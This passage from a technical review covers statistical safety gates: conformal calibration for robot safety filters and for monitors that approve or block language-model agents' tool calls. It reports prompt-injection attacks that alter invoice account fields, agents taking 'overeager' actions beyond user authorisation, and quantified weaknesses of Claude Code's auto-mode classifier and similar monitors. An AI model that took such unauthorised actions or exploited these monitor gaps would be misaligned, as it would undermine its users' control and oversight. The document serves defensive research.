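Suppose the target error rate α is 20%. The program records how far each forecast deviates from the outcome and starts with a margin that covers 80% of past deviations. An error is an outcome outside the margin. After every outcome, the program updates a working level αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η · (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. The next margin covers a share 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past deviations. With η = 0.05, one error lowers the working level from 20% to 16%, so the next margin covers 84% of past deviations. A success raises the level by one percentage point, so four successes undo one error.

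The proof needs no assumption about how the data arise. If the working level falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite, errors become impossible and the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, every outcome counts as an error and the level falls. It therefore never leaves the range from −η to 1 + η. Since errors and successes move it by fixed amounts, the error rate after T steps cannot be far from the target:

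|error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (ηT)

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock volatility with a target error rate of 10%. During the 2008 financial crisis, a method with a fixed level failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive method stayed close to its target.

### What the guarantee is worth early on

If the target is 20%, the step size is 0.05 and the starting value equals the target, the bound is 17/T. After 17 steps it is 1, which any error rate satisfies. After 100 steps it is 0.17, so the error rate may be anywhere from 3% to 37%. After 1,000 steps it is 0.017.

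Only an excess of errors matters for safety, and the same proof limits this excess more tightly. The limit of 17 applies to how far errors can fall short of the target. They can exceed it by at most (0.2 + 0.05)/0.05, or 5. This allows up to 8 errors in the first 17 steps, 25 in the first 100 and 205 in the first 1,000. The first six steps could still all be errors, and one may be enough to send the cleaning robot down the stairs. With the smaller step size that Gibbs and Candès used, 0.005, the excess could reach 41 errors.

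A strict limit on the average also makes individual steps less reliable. Suppose a perfect threshold gave an independent 20% chance of error at every step. The number of errors in 1,000 steps would typically differ from 200 by about 13, but ACI never allows more than 205. To stay within its limits, ACI becomes too cautious when chance has produced many errors and too lax when it has produced few, even in an environment that never changes. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that any method has this problem if its limit on the average's deviation from the target shrinks faster than 1/√T, as ACI's does. Reducing the step size over time makes the fluctuations smaller, but it also makes the margin slower to react to later changes.

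### An average does not restrict when errors occur

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a trivial method that doesn't use the data. For a target error rate of 20%, it uses the widest possible margin for the first 80% of steps and a margin of zero for the rest. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar baseline that cycles between infinite and empty intervals. Both methods have the right average error rate but are useless as forecasts. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) concludes that a correct long-run rate does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time.

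Suppose the cleaning robot spends 950 steps in an empty corridor and 50 beside the stairs. If its filter is right at every step in the corridor and wrong at every step beside the stairs, the error rate is 5%, a quarter of what the target allows. A learned filter may well fail this way, because its training data usually consists mostly of safe, routine situations.

### The first steps of ACoFi

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply ACI to the reachability safety value, the closest the system will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can. Their critic Q(s, a) predicts this value for an action, V(s) is the value of the best action in a state, and l(s) is the current margin to failure. After each action leads to a new state s′, the program computes

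R = (1 − γ) · l(s) + γ · min(l(s), V(s′))

which is also the critic's training target. The discount factor γ is 0.98 in the experiments. The deviation is Q(s, a) − R, or zero if that is negative, because only overestimates of safety are dangerous. If q is the current margin from ACI, the task policy's next action passes if

Q(s, a) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ) · l(s)

where ε is a small safety threshold. Otherwise the fallback takes the action with the highest Q. Suppose the cleaning robot is 2.5 metres from the stairs, ε is 0.1 and q is 0.3. An action then needs a value of at least 0.45, so one with a value of 0.5 passes. If q rises to 0.4, the filter refuses it.

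The program starts with no recorded deviations. With n recorded, it can set a finite margin only if the working level is at least 1/(n + 1). The table shows the first five steps with a target of 20% and a step size of 0.05, assuming the critic doesn't overestimate safety on the first step.

| Step | Working level | Level needed | Margin | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | 0 | an action supplied in advance |
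| 2 | 21% | 50% | infinite | fallback |
| 3 | 22% | 33% | infinite | fallback |
| 4 | 23% | 25% | infinite | fallback |
| 5 | 24% | 20% | largest deviation so far | task policy, if its action passes |

If the critic overestimates on the first step, the working level drops to 16% and the fallback keeps control through step 5. Huriot and colleagues recommend choosing a safe first action because the filter does not check it.

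This is a cautious start if the fallback is safe. However, a step with an infinite margin counts as correct even if the fallback drives the robot over the edge. And when the task policy first acts, three of the four recorded deviations come from the fallback's actions, which may be much easier to predict than the task policy's.

ACoFi may also react slowly after a long run of accurate predictions. In ordinary ACI, the working level cannot rise far above 1, because every outcome then counts as an error. In ACoFi, when the margin is zero, errors occur only if the critic overestimates, so the level can keep rising. After 950 steps without an overestimate, the margin stays at zero through almost 240 overestimates in a row, until errors make up 20% of the record. A typical critic is noisy and overestimates slightly on many ordinary steps, which keeps the level near 20%, where five errors in a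 row make the margin infinite.

### How a wrong critic can pass the check

The value R is calculated from the current distance l(s) and the critic's own estimate one step later, so it is not an independent measurement of safety. If the critic's current and next estimates are too high by similar amounts, most of the error cancels out, as Fujimoto and colleagues showed for critics in general. With a discount factor of 0.98, a critic that rates every state one metre too safe produces a deviation of only two centimetres. The current distance reveals the error only when the critic predicts that the robot will stay farther from the stairs than it already is.

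Suppose the robot moves from a dry floor onto a slippery one, 5 metres from the stairs and at 2 metres per second. The critic was trained on dry floors, where the robot needs 2 metres to stop, but on the slippery floor it needs 4. While the robot keeps rolling, the critic's value falls exactly as predicted, so the program records no deviation, even after the robot comes within 4 metres of the stairs and can no longer stop in time. The filter doesn't make it brake until about 2 metres from the stairs, and deviations first appear then. Ignoring the discount, the first tenth of a second of braking reveals an overestimate of about 0.1 metres, although the true error is 2 metres.

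ACoFi's critic takes a world model's latent as input, so the check also misses any hazard that the latent leaves out, like the block in the maze. The critic's values before and after the action both omit such a hazard, so they can agree despite it.

The fallback depends on the same critic. A moving threshold may also hand control to the fallback in states that were rare in training. Tabbara and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ACoFi, suspected that their own filters did this, and they suggest training such filters on trajectories collected with several switching thresholds.

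### What Huriot and colleagues claim

Huriot and colleagues describe their guarantee as soft rather than hard. In the long run, the value V(s′) falls below a precomputed limit on at most a fraction α of steps, and this limit is at least ε whenever the task policy acts. They expect the fallback to be safer than continuing with the task, but do not claim that it is safe. They regard early violations as the feedback that makes the filter more cautious. They also note that a negative learned value does not make failure inevitable, because the critic may be too pessimistic.

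To connect this guarantee with real safety, they assume that observed errors track changes in actual danger. That is plausible when a disturbance, such as a motor randomly speeding up or slowing down, shows up within a step. On the slippery floor, the assumption fails until the robot brakes. They also suggest keeping the error record between tasks, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones. This helps if the tasks share the same source of error, but a long record from easy tasks may delay the response to a hard one.

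The guarantee covers all steps, including the fallback's, so it does not support the paper's stronger claim that at least 1 − α of the task policy's own steps will satisfy the safety constraint. In the second experiment, with a target error rate of 20%, the fallback acted on 424 of 1,000 steps. If all of the roughly 200 permitted errors occurred on the other 576, the task policy would violate the constraint on 35% of its steps.

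### What the experiments counted

The first experiment used a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times per run while avoiding two obstacles, which its steering controller ignored. The filter learned from overhead images of a car moving at constant speed. In some tests, the researchers changed the speed, the steering or both at random, by up to 100%. They compared ACoFi, set to a target of 20%, to a fixed threshold of 0.1 on the same critic. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

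| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car always reached its goals. The fallback acted on 22 to 26 steps per run with ACoFi and 10 to 18 with the fixed threshold. The relative improvement was smallest when both speed and steering were random.

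The second experiment used a harder driving benchmark in which a car used images to navigate among fixed and movable obstacles. This table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, target 50% | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, target 40% | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
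| ACoFi, target 30% | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, target 20% | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, target 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At its strictest setting, ACoFi cut unsafe steps from 140.1 to 19.9, while goals reached fell from 1.16 to 0.80. Huriot and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff. But both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, which was 5.92 without a filter. The best evidence for adapting the threshold is that ACoFi had far fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold even when it used the fallback about equally often, apparently because it intervened at better moments.

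In both ACoFi experiments, a step counts as unsafe if the learned value falls below the limit, so the same critic is used to control the filter and to evaluate it. The filter tends to keep the system in states that the critic rates as safe, including those it rates too highly. The researchers trained the critic on true distances to the obstacles, which the simulator provides, but did not report how often the cars collided. The results therefore show that ACoFi keeps the learned value high, which is only indirect evidence of fewer accidents.

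Zhou and colleagues judged their adaptive cruise-control filter by whether whole episodes stayed safe, although its 90% target applied only to single-step predictions. The filter kept 2,262 of 2,400 episodes safe, compared with 1,785 for an ordinary barrier-function filter and 2,375 for a robust one. Its success rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than that of a filter based on ACI.

### Adjusting decisions by their observed losses

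Conformal decision theory avoids the critic's self-check if the loss comes from observed outcomes. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust a setting λ that determines how aggressively the agent acts:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (target − lossₜ)

The loss might be the share of objects a robot has just dropped. After t steps, the average loss exceeds the target by at most ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t. This bound requires a setting λ_safe that is cautious enough to bring the average loss down to the target within K steps. A forecaster can always use an interval that includes every possible outcome, but a robot may have no safe enough behaviour, so its designers need to know that one exists.

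In one test, a simulated robot crossed a plaza among pedestrians whose movements came from real recordings. The controller adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, aiming for an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest one. With step sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With a step size of 50, it collided with a pedestrian even though its average distance of 3.3 metres met the target.

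For comparison, the researchers used ACI to set the size of the zones the robot had to avoid around predicted pedestrian positions. That robot took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at all three step sizes tested. One reason was that the zones sometimes became infinitely large, which forced the robot to stop, and pedestrians then ran into it. All these results come from one recorded scene with the same start and goal.

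In a second test, the controller set the speed of a conveyor belt from which a robot picked up items. In 1,000 simulated runs, the average share of failed grasps never exceeded the 5% target, and the robot grasped about as many items as one with the ideal speed set in advance. An average suits this task because a failed grasp does limited damage and the robot can continue. If the failure were a fall down the stairs, the controller would receive its first useful signal only after the accident.

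*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) applies the theory to barrier functions for robots that must avoid one another. The program receives the other robots' true positions one step later and uses the prediction errors to adjust the safety constraint. ACoFi cannot do the same because its images do not show the full state and no sensor measures the true safety value.

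### Treating uncertainty as a failure in advance

ACoFi and conformal decision theory adapt only after something has gone wrong. The uncertainty-aware filter by Seo and colleagues counts strong disagreement among several predictive networks as a failure, so it can steer away from an unfamiliar situation before entering it. A simulation showed the need for this. It had two danger zones, one of which the car had never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted a path into that zone, the imagined car suddenly jumped to a safe place. A critic trained on such predictions would learn that driving into the zone is safe.

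Their measure excludes disagreement due to ordinary randomness, which more data would not remove. In the block-stacking task described earlier, a measure that included this randomness led to slightly fewer failures (18% instead of 20%) but left many more attempts unfinished (28% instead of 8%). Two methods that used conservative training losses without measuring uncertainty failed in 33% and 41% of attempts, and the second did no better than having no filter.

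Seo and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement before use and keep it fixed. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%. The researchers also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, replaying 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with their filter than with one that ignored uncertainty.

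Huriot and colleagues object that such a filter can be too cautious, because it avoids unfamiliar situations even when they are harmless. ACoFi would let the robot enter them, and would widen its margin if the critic's predictions turned out to be too optimistic. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may be wrong even in situations their filter classifies as familiar.

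## Risk thresholds on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs such as an email client or a command line. Each call names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a recipient and a message. A gate can check each call before it runs. The danger score usually comes from a classifier or a second language model that reads the call, because no sensor measures how close an email comes to leaking a password.

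Many of these gates have more than two outcomes. For example, a gate might allow every call that scores below 10%, send those between 10% and 60% to a person, and block the rest. The person decides the uncertain cases, and the thresholds determine how many calls that person reviews.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, study a simple gate that acts on an answer if its confidence score is high enough and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. They attached a small linear classifier to a frozen language model and trained it to predict whether the model's answers were correct. The classifier did much better than the model's ratings of its own answers. Over 10,705 answers, the model used only 8 distinct scores when it rated its answers as it gave them, and 13 when it judged them in a separate call. With so few values, moving the threshold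 by one step changes the decision on many answers at once. They choose their threshold on a validation sample and do not guarantee the error rate of the accepted answers.

### Limiting an expected loss

Conformal risk control provides such a guarantee. Split conformal calibration limits the probability of one kind of error, such as accepting a hazard. Conformal risk control limits an expected loss, which can be any number from 0 to 1, so a leaked password could count as 1 and an email to the wrong colleague as 0.2. Loosening the threshold must never reduce the loss on any recorded call. Given n recorded calls, the program picks the most permissive threshold λ that satisfies

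(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss that call i would have caused under threshold λ, and α is the limit. The extra 1 is the worst-case loss for the next call. If the recorded calls and the next one are exchangeable, the expected loss of the next call is at most α.

With 199 recorded calls and a limit of 2%, the total loss from accepted calls can be at most 3, which allows three leaked passwords or 15 misdirected emails. As with split conformal calibration, the minimum limit depends on the number of records, and here it is 1/(n + 1), or 0.5%. If the calibration set contains only hazards and each accepted hazard counts as a loss of 1, the formula gives the same threshold as the counting rule for split conformal calibration.

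### A guarantee that covers only false alarms

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, calibrate on legitimate events instead of hazards. For a new input with score s, they compute

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few legitimate inputs look as suspicious as the one being tested. Inputs with p above 10% pass, those between 1% and 10% go to an analyst, and those between 0.5% and 1% go to a specialist. The gate automatically blocks inputs with p at 0.5% or below, but people can reverse the block. With 2,000 legitimate examples, the gate blocks an input if nine or fewer of them score as high or higher.

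If new legitimate inputs are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, at most 1% of them get a p-value of 1% or less. This guarantee does not limit missed attacks, because the calibration set contains no dangerous inputs. A score that rates every attack as harmless would satisfy it. The guarantee also still holds when attackers learn to write less suspicious messages and get through more often.

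Bista and colleagues tested the method on phishing and spam emails, not on tool calls. The table shows the results for a false alarm limit of 1%. The ordinary threshold is chosen on validation data to meet the same limit.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, conformal | Misses, ordinary | Misses, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
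| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 43.6% |

GPT-4o's misses rose so much because it gave only ten distinct scores. The threshold that caught 89% of the dangerous emails had a false alarm rate of 1.5%, and the next stricter one caught only 56%. Averaging three randomised answers from GPT-4o produced 105 distinct scores and reduced misses to 27%, with a false alarm rate of about 0.5%.

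The guarantee also failed when the legitimate emails came from a different archive than the calibration emails. BERT's false alarm rate then reached 2.1% in one test, and GPT-4o's reached 1.7% in another. Bista and colleagues recommend that people review everything until at least 1,000 legitimate examples are available.

### A rare field can fail far more often than the average

An agent that has to pay an invoice may read an email with hidden text that substitutes another account number. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the arguments of a tool call ("fields") carry very different risks. Outside text may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should never determine an account or a password. The paper gives each field a role, such as target, credential, command or content. A loss occurs when outside text has changed a field against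 the user's intent and the gate lets the call through.

A limit on the overall loss rate protects rare roles poorly. Suppose the limit is 2% and an agent fills in 10,000 fields, 500 (5%) of which are credentials. The limit allows 200 losses. If they all fall on credentials, 40% of the credentials are compromised, but the overall rate is still 2%. In general, under an overall limit α, a role that makes up a share p of the fields can have a loss rate of up to α/p. To guarantee a loss rate of at most 2% for credentials with an overall limit alone, engineers would have to lower that limit to 0.1%, which would also block a lot of harmless text.

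The effect also appeared on InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks, where a gate with an overall limit of 10% had a loss rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field. The maze gate that could not detect the block had the same weakness.

Rahman and colleagues therefore apply conformal risk control to each role separately. A limit of 1% then requires at least 99 recorded fields for each role. They had 145 to 531 target fields per model but never more than 22 credential fields, so they pooled credentials with targets and commands. The certificate covers the pool as a whole, so credentials could again fail more often than the average. No credential field failed in the tests, but the tests included only about 91 of them across all models, enough to support a limit of about 3%.

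The next table comes from replaying recorded runs of six language models from 2024 and 2025. When the gate detects a suspicious field, it can refuse the call or restore the field to a trusted value.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Harmless fields changed or blocked | Tasks completed, refusing | Tasks completed, restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One threshold for all fields | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
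| One threshold per role | 0.0% | 30.6% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

The comparison favours the role thresholds on safety because their limits for the critical roles were 1% or 2%, while the single threshold's limit was 10%. When Rahman and colleagues calibrated four kinds of single threshold to a 1% limit for target fields, each still either exceeded the limit, with a loss rate of up to 21.2%, or left almost no tasks completed with one of the models. A live agent might complete more tasks than the replayed agents, which could not try another approach after a refusal.

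Even with a separate limit for each role, the measured loss rate depends on how common attacks are, because the average includes fields that nobody attacked. If attackers target 1% of the account numbers, a gate that lets every attack through has a loss rate of only 1%. This made little difference in the test data, where 85% to 94% of the target fields were attacked. Engineers can avoid the problem by calibrating only on attacked fields.

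The danger score in these experiments is a fixed formula that compares a field's similarity to the outside text with its similarity to the user's request. When the harmful value did not appear word for word in the outside text, a score of this kind ranked attacks worse than chance. Recalibrated role thresholds still kept the loss rate at 0.04%, but the gate changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields. Calibration made a useless score safe by making the gate refuse almost everything, as it did with the random scores that Luo and colleagues tested on a grasping robot.

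### Scoring a whole run

An answer can look fine even though it rests on a wrong document or a faulty tool result from several steps earlier. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, therefore score the agent's whole trajectory, from the request through every search and tool call to the final answer. If step j has a risk score Sⱼ, the trajectory's score is

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T)

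The combined score for a run would be the probability of at least one failure if the step scores were independent probabilities. Three steps with scores of 10%, 20% and 5% give a combined score of 32%. Fifty steps at 2% each give 64%, so a long run can get a high score even if every step has a low one.

Conformal risk control sets a threshold using complete recorded runs. Steps within a run may depend on each other, as long as the runs are exchangeable. If a run's score exceeds the threshold, the system abstains, searches again, uses a safer tool or asks a person.

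A check at the end comes too late for tool calls that have already run, so the method also updates an alarm value M during the run:

M ← M · exp(η(R − α) − ψ)

R is the latest loss, and η determines how strongly the alarm reacts. The correction ψ keeps M from growing on average while the risk is acceptable. M starts at 1, and the alarm goes off when M reaches 1/δ. If the risk stays acceptable, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most δ.

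Suppose α is 8%, δ is 5%, η is 2 and each loss is either 0 or 1. A failure then multiplies M by about 4.9 and a success by about 0.66. Two failures at the start bring M to 24, above the alarm level of 20. After 100 successes, triggering the alarm would take 28 failures in a row unless the designers reset it or changed η. ACoFi's threshold can react slowly after a long accurate period for a similar reason. The theorem limits false alarms but not the delay in detecting a real problem. The alarm also depends on measuring losses while the agent is still working, which requires an automatic check because human audits come later.

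To handle drift, the program gives more weight to recorded runs that resemble the current ones. It also estimates a margin by which the true loss could exceed the target because of remaining differences and limited data. In a test with a target of 8%, the median margin after the shift was 67.5 percentage points, while the measured loss was 0.3%. A margin that large makes the bound nearly useless as a guarantee, and Opoku and Banahene present it as a warning sign.

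Most of the measured benefit came from scoring the whole trajectory rather than only the final answer. In 20 repetitions of a simulation in which searches and tools became less reliable, the average loss after the shift was 11.0% with a threshold on the final answer's score, 2.4% with a fixed threshold on the trajectory's score, and 1.9% with the full method.

### How often thresholds failed after a shift

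The best evidence on distribution shift comes from tasks simpler than tool use. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six language models on extracting information from text, answering questions and classifying inputs. Each threshold was meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a target. On new data similar to the calibration data, the error rate stayed within the target for all 80 thresholds certified by the most effective method.

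Fixed thresholds did far worse after the data shifted. They exceeded the target in 15 of 25 tests (60%) when the new data came from a later part of the same dataset, and in 14 of 16 (88%) when it came from a different dataset. A version of adaptive conformal inference reduced the failures within the same dataset to 1 of 25. The printed update rule would accept more answers after an error, but this is presumably a misprint, given that result. When the dataset changed, the adaptive version still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests at all seven step sizes.

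Those 16 tests were very demanding because the models gave wrong answers to 40% to 84% of the new inputs and the target was 10%. If the error rate without a gate is μ and the target is α, even a gate that refused only wrong answers would have to refuse at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all inputs. With the 10% target, that is a third of inputs when μ is 40% and 82% when μ is 84%. Engineers can estimate μ from a small labelled sample before calibrating the gate. If they cannot accept that many refusals, no threshold will meet their target.

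Rahman and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for each role that Zhou and colleagues proved for cruise control. The expected loss is at most the old limit plus the largest change in the probability of any event. This bound can be very loose. When they gradually added noise to the score, the loss under a fixed role threshold first exceeded its 2% limit at a change of about 41 percentage points, where the bound was 43%.

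In eight other tests with new models and attacks, frozen role thresholds always stayed within the 2% limit, while a frozen single threshold did so 57.5% of the time. Role thresholds set without the conformal correction did equally well, so separating the roles mattered more here than the correction.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a customer's message. Their danger score was a small regression that predicted errors from signals such as the model's probabilities. They certified a threshold on the original tasks, and a drift detector could switch unfamiliar inputs to a stricter threshold. The table shows how many of 27 tests on shifted data exceeded a 10% error target, with the average share of inputs answered in brackets.

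| Score and threshold | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified on original and practice data | 15 (43%) | 5 (56%) |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 (54%) | 9 (74%) |
| Learned score from uncertainty signals, certified on original and practice data | 5 (38%) | 3 (56%) |
| Full learned score, certified on original data | 4 (33%) | 6 (60%) |
| The same with the drift detector | 4 (33%) | 6 (60%) |
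| The same with the stricter threshold for every input | 3 (33%) | 2 (53%) |

The drift detector made no difference to these counts. For the smaller model, replacing the highest option probability with a learned score cut the failures from 15 to 5. Using the stricter threshold everywhere gave the fewest failures, but Saeed and colleagues found this only afterwards and say it needs confirmation. With a target of 5%, the full method had no failures because it answered very few of the shifted inputs, none with the smaller model and only 1.4% with the larger one.

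The researchers also removed the correct option from some lists, so every remaining option was wrong. The full method still answered about 60% of these inputs. Its drift detector reads only the text of the request, which had not changed.

### When refusals count as safe

A low average loss can hide dangerous calls if every refusal counts as zero loss. Suppose a gate accepts 20 of 100 calls and 10 of those do harm. The average loss over all 100 calls is 10%, which meets a 10% target, but half of the accepted calls are harmful. An adaptive threshold can therefore reach its target by refusing more calls, even if the ones it accepts become more dangerous.

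Kotte's adaptive thresholds control the average loss over all inputs, counting each refusal as zero. In tests on a new dataset, the runs that met the target refused 75% to 100% of the inputs. ToolChain-CRC also counts a refused run as zero. In one experiment it intervened in 90% of runs, so its 8% target would have allowed failures in about 83% of the accepted ones. The measured loss was 0.2% across all runs, or roughly 2% of accepted runs. SHIFT-JEV's targets and Kotte's certified thresholds avoid this problem because they limit the error rate among accepted answers.

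Online correction also requires data on how the accepted calls turned out, but a company may not discover for weeks, if ever, that its agent leaked a password. If the program counts unreported harm as success, it will loosen the threshold.

Even complete records of the accepted calls would not be enough for a safety guarantee. Kotte proves that a method that sees only the outcomes of answers it accepts, and accepts at least some, cannot guarantee the error rate among them under arbitrary distribution shift. The method has no evidence about a new kind of input until it accepts one, and by then any error has already happened. Here, censored feedback prevents such a guarantee rather than preserving a false alarm.

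The solution is to label refused inputs too. Kotte tested a monitor that keeps refusing inputs until the labelled data, including the refused inputs, supports a threshold. The monitor stayed within the target in all 16 tests with a new dataset. On data where the target was attainable, it accepted 65% to 97% of the inputs. With tool calls, someone would have to judge what a refused deletion, for example, would have done, so the gate would save less human work.

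### Which scores kept learning

None of these studies trains its danger score continuously while the gate is in use. Only SHIFT-JEV retrains its model, and it does so in batches.

| Study | Score in use | Threshold in use |
|---|---|---|
| Alves and Vermeersch | Frozen | Fixed |
| Bista and colleagues | Frozen | Fixed until recalibration |
| Rahman and colleagues | Fixed formula | Fixed or recalibrated |
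| Opoku and Banahene | Fixed rule | Adjusts to similar past runs |
| Kotte | Frozen | Fixed or moved after outcomes |
| Saeed and colleagues | Frozen between batches | Recertified after each batch |

When labelled data from a new task arrive, SHIFT-JEV trains an updated model. It keeps the update only if accuracy on held-out examples of the new task improves significantly and accuracy on earlier tasks drops by at most five percentage points. It then uses 160 further labelled examples to certify a threshold for the new task. After four such stages, 11.6% of the smaller model's accepted answers on its original tasks were wrong, above the 10% target, compared with 4.7% for the larger model. These figures come from one training run per model, and each certificate allows a 10% chance that the true error rate is above the target.

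### Published error rates of a deployed gate

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a gate called auto mode that approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, which is a language model with a fixed set of instructions, parts of which users can customise. Read-only tools and edits to files within the project run without this check. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to approve something dangerous.

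The classifier outputs only yes or no, so it has no numerical threshold to calibrate and no statistical guarantee. Its first stage decides immediately and errs towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
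|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The miss rate was 17% of 52 actions, or about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

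After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, control returns to the user, or the process ends if no user is present. This limits repeated attempts, but three may be enough for a dangerous command to get through. If an agent proposed three dangerous commands and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one would run would be 43%. The classifier probably makes similar errors on similar commands, which would lower this figure.

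Auto mode became the default for several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

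Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attack the classifier. After the company gave the classifier more information about its environment, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, but it also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that the company had never seen.

An outside test produced much worse figures. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 253 actions in tasks such as deleting branches and restarting services, with instructions that varied in specificity. The gate missed 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did. A language model labelled which actions were unauthorised, with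 some human checking, so the results depend partly on its labels.

OpenAI has a similar gate for its programming agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the main agent works. The paper warns that this reviewer does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones.

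## Rejecting actions by the most cautious plausible hypothesis

The gates on tool calls reduce all uncertainty about an action to one score. A score of 4% may reflect a known small risk, or a small chance that the agent is wrong about the world and the action is far more dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gate that distinguishes these cases. It weights many hypotheses about the world by the evidence, and refuses an action if any still-plausible hypothesis predicts too much danger. One of the paper's two main theorems holds from the first action, before anything has converged, but it requires exact weights, which a neural network does not provide.

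### Averaged danger and cautious danger

A hypothesis here assigns a probability to everything the system might observe and to each action causing harm. Its prior is its weight before any data, and its posterior is its weight afterwards. Bayes' rule computes the posteriors by multiplying each prior by the probability that its hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

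Suppose the cleaning robot considers two hypotheses, a dry floor and a slippery floor, each with a prior of 50%. A brake test succeeds 90% of the time on a dry floor and 30% of the time on a slippery one. After two successes, the dry floor has a weight of 0.5 · 0.9² = 0.405 and the slippery floor 0.5 · 0.3² = 0.045, so the posterior is 90% for dry and 10% for slippery. Driving past the stairs has a danger of 1% on a dry floor and 30% on a slippery one. The averaged danger is 0.9 · 1% + 0.1 · 30% = 3.9%, which is below a 5% threshold, so the action would be allowed. The cautious danger, the highest among the plausible hypotheses, is 30%, so the action would be rejected.

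The averaged danger is accurate for the robots as a group. If half of all buildings have slippery floors, 3.9% of the robots that passed two brake tests will fall on this drive. But one in ten of those robots is in a building where the danger is 30%, which the average doesn't show. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The others may outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate of the danger can never be lower than the correct one.

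### Independent and identically distributed data

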